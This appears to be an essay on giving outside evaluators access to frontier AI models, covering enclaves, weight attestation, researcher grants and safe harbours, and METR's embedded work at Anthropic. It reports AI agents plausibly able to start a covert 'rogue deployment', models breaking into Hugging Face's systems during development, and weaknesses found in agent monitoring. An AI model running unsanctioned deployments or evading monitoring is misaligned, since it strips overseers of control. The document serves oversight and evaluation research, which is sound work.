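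She could instead send 150 prompts at a time. Each batch has about a 95% chance of including the next feature she needs, so three batches would find all three features about 86% of the time. The approvals would take less than an hour and a half. She would use three times as many prompts, but extra prompts are much less of a burden than extra meetings.

This works only if she receives full answers, not just a score for each batch. It also works better for a search with a clear pattern than for an open-ended investigation, where a tester may want to change her approach after every reply.

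The parties could also approve an automated tester that runs inside the enclave, reads each answer and writes the next prompt in response. After one approval, it could continue for thousands of turns without revealing its prompts to the developer, and the human tester could read the transcripts afterwards. But such agents can get stuck on one idea, as Anthropic's auditing agents did, so people would still need to start further runs.

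### What the results can give away

The agreed output limits how much information either side can extract. Consider a test in which a model gives 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each:

| What leaves the enclave | Approximate maximum amount of information |
|---|---|
| The number of harmful answers | 10 bits |
| The full text, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | 600 kilobytes |
| The activations from one layer, with 6,000 two-byte numbers per token | 3.6 gigabytes |

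Most of this would be useless to a thief, and even the activations are small compared with the hundreds of gigabytes in a large model's weights. The table shows why a developer might readily release a score but hesitate over activations. The two sides must also check the evaluator's code, because a malicious program could try to hide pieces of the weights in its output, and it could hide far more in a file of activations than in a score.

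A developer that never sees the questions in a double-blind test could still inflate its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that did this on a public leaderboard with 27 private versions. If all 27 were equally good and chance moved each score by about two points (one standard deviation), the best score would be roughly four points too high on average. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of runs or by publishing every score.

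### Access to internal signals

An enclave could also let testers examine a model's internals without taking a copy. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a standard interface through which evaluators could request selected internal signals, but not the raw parameters. Controls on everything they took out would limit how much of the model anyone could reconstruct. The proposal includes three ways to divide control of the system, so that developers and evaluators with different concerns could find one they trust. The underlying hardware is ready for use, according to the proposal, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

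Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of a similar design. Its interface would let an evaluator record activations, alter them, see which parts of the model handle each token, and compute gradients. Pour Demain used an open-source tool from the UK institute to show that an evaluator could record activations inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company provided the enclave, report that the protection made recording 33–38% slower.

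That figure compares inspection inside an enclave with inspection outside one, and inspection is slow even without an enclave. Normally the graphics chip records a sequence of operations and replays it for each token, which saves many exchanges with the main processor. The inspection tool has to turn off this shortcut to copy the activations as each layer runs. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal use, 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. Inspection in an enclave took almost five times as long as normal use, and most of the delay came from the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better version could keep the shortcut for layers that the evaluator is not inspecting.

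A fivefold slowdown is acceptable for a few thousand prompts, but might rule out long agent tasks. It is even less certain whether the output controls can block model theft without also blocking useful research. A tester who may export only summaries has to know in advance which summaries she needs. She would have more freedom if an interface let her run new analyses on stored activations and release only the results, but results that look harmless could still be combined to copy the model.

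### Proving which model answered

AVERI also relied on Google to supply the model's weights. Hardware attestation normally covers the software that an enclave loads when it starts, but the weights can be loaded later as data. Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that the weights were the same as those behind the commercial Flash-Lite. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may be tempted to give evaluators a version that behaves better and sell customers one that is more useful.

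A developer could address this with a cryptographic commitment. Before the test, it publishes a hash of the weights, which identifies the file without revealing its contents. The enclave hashes the weights it receives and includes the result in its signed report. If the two hashes match, the developer supplied the file it committed to. Tinfoil (2026) has built such a system, Modelwrap, which lets customers check on every request that a server is using the published weights.

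To prove that customers get the same model that the evaluator tested, the developer would have to run its commercial service on attested hardware too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for such a service. The AI chips can have built-in protection, or the developer can connect them to a separate enclave on an ordinary processor. The service could include the hash of its weights with each response, for anyone to compare with the hash from the evaluation.

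Matching weights would not guarantee matching behaviour. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a case in which Anthropic's systems interfered with some of its Fable model's answers without telling users. After public criticism, Anthropic changed course and now visibly sends certain questions about developing advanced AI to another model, Opus 4.8. A developer can make such changes without altering the weights or their hash. A useful commitment would also have to cover the system prompt, the filters and the rules that send some questions to a different model. Developers change these parts often, and each change would produce a new fingerprint. That would be inconvenient, but it would show customers when an evaluation no longer applied to the system they were using.

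Other methods do not need enclaves. In principle, a developer could attach a mathematical proof to each answer showing that a particular model had produced it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing proofs of this kind require too much computation for large models, and they are working on proofs that require less. An inspector could also put the same questions to the public service and the tested version and compare the answers. This takes little effort and could catch a crude substitution, but it could miss a version that behaves differently only in rare cases.

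Attestation could also help readers who took no part in a test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of results, each with a hardware-signed record of the test that produced it. Its prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost 21.7 times as much as running a model on a graphics chip, though protected graphics chips should reduce that considerably. With such a registry, AVERI could have published a score for Gemini that anyone could trace to a particular model and test, without revealing the questions.

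## Access programmes for academic and independent researchers

AVERI and Singapore's institute tested Gemini by agreement with Google, but most researchers have no such agreement with a developer. They open an ordinary API account, pay for what they use and accept the same terms as any other customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give some of them free credits, which lower the cost of access but rarely let researchers see or do more than other customers can.

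### What the programmes offer

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants for work on responsible deployment, risk and social impact. OpenAI particularly encourages early-stage researchers and those with little funding to apply. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* limits grants to AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority. It does not list an academic affiliation as a requirement, so independent researchers may have a better chance there. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and does not explain its rejections.

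Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* offers academics credits and higher rate limits (caps on how fast an account can send queries). According to a copy of the page at Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google welcomes work on evaluation methods, including those for safety, and can withdraw the credits at its discretion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | Faculty, staff and PhD students |
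| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, rarely more | Amount not published |
| Beyond the public API | Nothing | Nothing | Higher rate limits |
| Who selects, and how often | OpenAI, every three months | Anthropic, monthly | Google, monthly |

Sources differ on whether OpenAI's programme is still available. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* described it as running in July 2026. *OpenAI for Startups*, an entry in a directory of startup offers, listed it as no longer available in September, but OpenAI's own application page describes it as open.

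Researchers in these programmes have more freedom to publish than METR, which needed OpenAI's approval for its reports. Anthropic's and Google's programme descriptions set no conditions on publication. OpenAI welcomes papers about its API in its *Sharing & publication policy*, but reserves the right to take unspecified "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a paper concerns security or misuse.

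The companies are more generous to scientists who use their models than to researchers who test them. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which focuses on biology, offers up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI promises free access for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that it will start with 10,000. Anthropic also funds safety research through a fellowship. Its pilot supported 10 to 15 people for six months. The fellows work with Anthropic mentors, so they are less independent than researchers who only receive credits.

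### What $1,000 pays for

API prices vary by model and change often. For example, a model might cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

A researcher wants to study an agent that takes 50 turns to complete a task. The instructions take up 5,000 tokens. Each turn adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and its tools return the rest. The API charges for the whole transcript at every turn, because the model has to read it again:

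Input = 50 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2.7 million tokens

Output = 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens

One run therefore costs $13.50 for input and about $0.63 for output. If the developer gives a 90% discount on text that the model has already processed, the total falls from $14.13 to about $2.44.

| Type of test | Cost of one run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One question of 200 tokens with an answer of 300 | $0.0085 | About 117,000 |
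| Agent task of 50 turns, with the discount | $2.44 | About 410 |
| Agent task of 50 turns, without the discount | $14.13 | 70 |
| Agent task of 100 turns, without the discount | $53.25 | 18 |

At half these prices, the grant would pay for twice as many runs. The grant easily covers a large set of single questions, but not much work with agents. Suppose the researcher splits 70 agent runs equally between two versions of a prompt, and the agent cheats in 20% of runs with one version and 40% with the other. She has slightly less than an even chance of a statistically significant result. With 410 runs, she would almost certainly detect the difference. The grant must also cover pilot runs, mistakes and any second model that grades the transcripts.

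### What researchers said they needed

Cost was one of the barriers that Bucknall and Trager heard about in 2023. One PhD student told them that API experiments became expensive when the results had to be statistically significant.

Their study combined interviews with a survey of published work. They collected relevant safety papers published since 2020 by five AI companies and research groups, then added papers that cited them, for a total of 66. For each paper, they recorded which model the researchers studied, how they accessed it and what they did with it. Private firms produced 37 of the papers, and 26 of those relied entirely on internal access. Of the 18 academic papers, 10 used open models, 5 an API and only 1 internal access. No paper on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone.

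The sample of papers began with company publications, so it probably overstates the share of research done with internal access. It also omits projects that researchers never started, though the 12 interviews provide some evidence about these. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in academia, said that access strongly influenced which projects they pursued. One explained that studying how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune it.

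Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who assumed that a model had been trained on human feedback and used this to explain its behaviour. After publication, the researcher found out that the model had not had this training, so the explanation did not apply.

Developers have since met some of these needs:

- **Fine-tuning** is now more widely available. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers and found that many of their APIs offered it. Anthropic offers it only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service, and its research credits do not cover it.
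- **Output probabilities** are partly available. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, noted that OpenAI provided scores for the five likeliest tokens. This helps with common answers but may leave out the rare ones that matter most in a safety test.
- **Stable versions** remained a problem in 2024. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not make it clear enough which version a researcher was using, or keep versions stable enough for others to repeat the work.
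- **Versions without safety training** are still hard to get. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* recalled that OpenAI had readily shared the base version of GPT-4, from before its training as an assistant. Helpful-only models were much harder to obtain, and another commenter thought that access to any unreleased model might now need government approval.

Companies appear to be publishing less information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on what they disclose and found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed many of its criteria and added new companies in 2025, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. However, the study also lists six companies whose individual scores fell, including major developers such as OpenAI, which lost 14 points.

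### Account bans and safe harbours

Researchers who can afford API access may still break the developer's terms by testing a model's safeguards, because those terms commonly prohibit attempts to get around safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images, costing the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

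A ban can also stop a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues say some researchers therefore choose milder tests or share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues who did carry out such research, so it shows how the threat of a ban deters researchers but not how many people it stopped from starting.

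Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, a developer could try to sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. NTIA notes that court rulings, including a 2021 Supreme Court decision on the computer fraud law, have not fully removed these fears.

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Those rules would require researchers to protect users' privavcy, avoid causing harm and usually keep a flaw confidential for up to 90 days after reporting it. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts,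 and would give them a transparent way to appeal if it did.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain the protection just by claiming to be researchers, because it depends on what people do. Someone who breaks the law or ignores the reporting rules would lose it, and the company's promise would not prevent a criminal prosecution.

Judging good faith afterwards works well for the legal safe harbour, because a court can examine a researcher's conduct. It is less convincing for the technical one, because a later finding of bad faith cannot undo a model giving a stranger usable instructions for a weapon. Longpre and colleagues recognise that companies need a way to tell researchers from attackers, and suggest that trusted institutions could approve people in advance. Advance approval seems necessary for the most dangerous subjects, but for tests of bias, copyright or flattery,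 a fair appeal after a suspension would probably be enough.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though its exact scope was unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* describes an OpenAI bug bounty that paid between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Participants had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised disclosure.

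In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The article also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. Anthropic, for example, supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks to coordinate the timing.

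Anthropic's research credits also don't exempt researchers from its usage policy, so a researcher could lose her account for using them to run jailbreak tests. Anthropic suggests that she instead apply to its bug bounty for jailbreaks or, if she already works closely with an Anthropic employee, have that person request an exemption for her.

By 2026, filters were hindering even researchers whose accounts were safe. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* said that safeguards against hacking had seriously disrupted their group's safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic accept applications for looser restrictions on cybersecurity work, but another commenter did not recall any equivalent for research on AI development.

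### Who should choose the researchers

Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators puts critics of the company at a disadvantage, because they are less likely to know someone there. The problem is wider than Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that contacts at OpenAI improved their chances of access. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that developers can favour projects that match their own priorities or pose less of a commercial threat. Neither report proves that a company rejected good research for these reasons, but outsiders would struggle to find out when companies do not explain their decisions.

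Several proposals would therefore give the choice to someone else. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board independent of the developer's own research, which would weigh each project's benefits against its risks and grant only the access it needs. Longpre and colleagues would let universities and nonprofits approve researchers and issue them traceable API keys, with each institution responsible for misuse of its keys. The US National AI Research Resource, a public programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers, could help choose the institutions, so that developers could not leave out institutions critical of them.

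Social media offers two precedents. Meta gave outside researchers access to user data with the University of Michigan as an intermediary. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving researchers a legal route to data from very large online platforms. Under Article 40, researchers studying systemic risks apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks their independence, funding and data security, then asks the platform for the data. The platform can request changes to protect security or trade secrets, but it does not choose the researchers.

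Harrington and Vermeulen propose an independently run programme for AI models too. They note that the Act may already cover some AI products on large platforms. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European research groups, used the Act to ask Microsoft for data about public use of its Copilot assistant. But usage data is no substitute for access to the model. Unlike a dataset, which a platform can hand over once, model access requires computing power, security and technical support for as long as the research lasts. An independent body choosing the researchers would also need staff to handle applications, and a developer could still undermine the programme by providing a poor interface.

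Independent selection would matter most for access that researchers cannot buy. An applicant who is refused credits can still pay for the public API, but can get a helpful-only model or an exemption from the filters only if the developer agrees.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can avoid most of these obstacles by studying an open-weight model on their own computers. They can keep the same version indefinitely, fine-tune it, inspect its activations and remove its safety training, and no company can suspend their account. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much safety testing used Meta's Llama models. Some legal limits remain, since the Llama 2 licence ended the rights of users who used the model's outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits.

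Results from open models may not apply to closed ones. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees gave the example of variable binding, in which a user tells the model that x and y stand for certain words and then uses x and y in the conversation. GPT-4 managed this easily, while the open models of the time struggled. The gap has since narrowed for many tasks. For example, OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss came close to the closed o3 model on biology tests. But researchers still cannot use open models to study a new ability that only closed models have.

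Two models with similar abilities can also behave differently because their training differed. For example, the Llama version of Anthropic's hidden-objective model resisted questioning methods that had sometimes worked on the original. A closed product includes filters and monitoring that a downloaded model lacks, so when the product refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.

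Some findings from open models carry over to closed ones. For example, attacks developed on open models have worked against closed models. The only way to know whether a finding carries over is to test it on the closed model. A researcher with a $1,000 credit grant can develop her test on an open model, where mistakes use up only computing time, and save the credits for a final comparison. This works well for a fixed set of questions, but in a long agent study the grant may run out before she can follow up on what the closed model does differently.

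## METR inside Anthropic

Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR went from reading Anthropic's risk reports to working on company computers in Anthropic's offices. Querying a model through an API shows how it responds to a tester, but METR also wanted to know how Anthropic uses its models internally, how it monitors them and how much they speed up work on the next ones. To learn this, it needed access to the company's records and staff.

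### How METR's access grew

In its risk reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For a first review, published in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

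In a review from May 2026, METR examined a report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

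METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. The report concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it very hard to stop.

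METR sent the four companies a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, but they had no right to approve it. Each could redact its own non-public information, and could leave the project silently until it had approved some of that information for release. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew because it disliked the results.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise. According to METR (2026), the tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, none of which seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic received the tester's 26-page report, while some METR staff received a redacted version, so few people at METR could judge the full evidence.

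Meanwhile, METR continued its ordinary tests before release, and Anthropic began to supply more information with them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, with little background from the company. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more time, tests and information to make a more confident assessment. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with visible reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's effect on research. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text.

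Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto publication.

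| Arrangement | METR's staff and time | What METR received | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reviews, from October 2025 | Three named authors for the October 2026 review | Risk reports; for some reviews also internal documents, written answers and interviews | In October 2026, Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Internal models with raw chains of thought; information on abilities, internal use and monitoring | METR, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw |
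| On-site pilot, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the internal monitoring and security systems | METR published a short account; the full report went to Anthropic |
| Assessment of research speed, August to October 2026 | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| Employee-like access, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions |

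### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

If AI models help to build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner, and people will have less time to check it. Outsiders can only estimate how far this has gone. In July, METR (2026) used public figures to estimate how much faster AI made Anthropic's researchers. One version of the calculation, which assumed that AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, gave a speedup factor between 2.33 and 2.66.

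METR listed several reasons why this figure could be too high. AI might write longer code for the same job, much of the extra code might be barely useful, and researchers might write some of it for enjoyment. Internal data could at least partly settle the question.

METR had access to such data from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed Anthropic employees. They neither asked nor were allowed to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The work was interactive in a different sense from a model test, because METR could ask the people who had produced a number what it meant and then decide what to request next.

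METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares two rates of progress:

Speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimated a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 months as it previously made in about 23.

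The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale has no natural unit. A rise from 80% to 90% of a set of tasks solved might be a larger or smaller improvement than an earlier rise from 60% to 70%, depending on how much harder the remaining tasks are. Under different assumptions about task difficulty, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

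METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Internal access helped most with models that Anthropic had not released. METR could place each one on the timeline by the date it became available to most employees. With these models included, a lasting change in the rate looked more plausible than a single jump. An outsider with only release dates would have missed some of the newest evidence.

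METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, and progress on them may not carry over to deciding which experiment is worth running.

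METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

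In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, but it is consistent with a twofold speedup in improving models. Suppose 55% of the time needed to improve a model went on work that AI now makes 12 times faster, and the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, stayed the same. The whole process would then take about half the original time (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50).

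### The public and private versions of a risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same risk report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

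The difference matters because Anthropic has made twofold acceleration a threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording was accurate about Anthropic's central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to the threshold.

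Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the November assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

That conclusion depends on what counts as the old rate. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for the company. If the fastest earlier rate was 1.2 times that average, progress at twice the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest rate. METR's average could also be higher than the rate without AI, because AI may already have helped somewhat in 2025. Cotra's reading is reasonable,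 but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

### What Anthropic redacted

Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

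METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Suppose METR had seen a graph showing that Anthropic could now train a model of a given quality with half as much computation as a year earlier. METR might have been able to write that a measure of algorithmic progress influenced its conclusion, but not to give the number. Readers would know roughly what kind of evidence was missing, but not how strongly it supported the conclusion.

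This is an improvement on silent redaction, but it still leaves METR to judge which redactions matter. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not note the removal of other details that supported its claims.

Readers can check the speed estimate better than other parts of the November assessment because it depends least on hidden material. METR's overall range of roughly 1.3 to 3 is nearly as wide as the 1.1 to 2.9 it got from benchmarks under different assumptions, so the redacted evidence does not seem to have narrowed the estimate much. Readers can also compare the estimate with METR's tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from such tests two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, though they add that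 these abilities are getting harder to measure.

Claims about the cause of the acceleration, and about whether it will continue, are much harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists as a central conclusion that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The material Anthropic removed includes details of the bottlenecks, so he and his readers have to take this conclusion largely on trust, although it matters more for the future than the exact speed-up so far.

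METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator who saw all of it might reach a different conclusion.

Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that many of them matched his own. This agreement shows that METR did not badly misread the company's data, but it is not an independent check, because both looked at the same evidence. It is also unclear which conclusions would benefit Anthropic, since rapid progress may attract investors but crossing a safety threshold brings scrutiny.

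The chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science asked about the redactions in late November. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. The company would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

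The reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its speed could help its rivals do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was studying. But this is a much stronger reason not to publish the evidence than not to show it in confidence to one more qualified reader. Anthropic already works with other evaluators and could let one of them read the full assessment and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

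Cotra (2026) had raised a broader concern in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. In her view, nobody can develop safety standards while only a few people see the evidence and others cannot examine how they judge it. A second confidential reader would make METR's conclusion more trustworthy, but would not let other researchers improve METR's methods.

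### A review from documents alone

In October, METR published a review of another part of the same August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. The review appeared five days after Anthropic announced employee-like access, but the reviewers did not have that access and worked solely from the internal version of the report.

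Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and had less confidence in the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they were less confident in its safeguards than they would have been from the public evidence alone.

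More access could have helped with these doubts. An evaluator inside the company can choose her own sample of transcripts, ask how staff handled a worrying one and rerun a test with a change. Reviewers who have only a report see only the examples its authors selected. They can notice that the argument is missing evidence, as METR did in May with the survey, but they can't get that evidence themselves.

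Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. In November, METR had stronger rights but published far less of its evidence, probably because deeper access produces more material that a company wants to keep secret. A short list of redactions is therefore not evidence of an open assessment, since the evaluator may have seen little worth redacting.

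METR's two reviews of the August report suggest that greater access may help reviewers reach more specific conclusions. Using only documents, METR could say that the evidence was inadequate, but when it had internal data and interviews, it could give a specific reason for thinking that Anthropic had already reached a threshold. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two reviews cover different risks.

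### The case for working inside the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sets out how such arrangements could work. It defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, among other industries.

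Charnock and colleagues see five benefits. On-site evaluators can look at sensitive systems under physical security, so less information has to leave the building. They can assess risks that depend on how the company uses its models, and they can follow up on unexpected findings. They may discover a weakness before it causes an incident, and if one happens, they already know the systems and have permission to investigate.

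Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the example supports its point. The danger also depended on the company's containment and monitoring, so evaluators would have needed access to more than the model.

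Evaluators working on site may see trade secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated operations, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. Developers may also fear findings that damage their reputation or bring legal trouble. The work takes up staff time for both evaluators and developers, though standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce this.

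Some of these protections could weaken an assessment. An employee may speak less openly if a company supervisor is listening, and evaluators who can't leave their assigned area are less likely to find unexpected problems. Restricting what evaluators can take out of the building would make more sense than restricting whom they can talk to.

Charnock and colleagues then work through seven design choices:

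| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
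| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
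| Who deals with serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later also government, if other measures fail |

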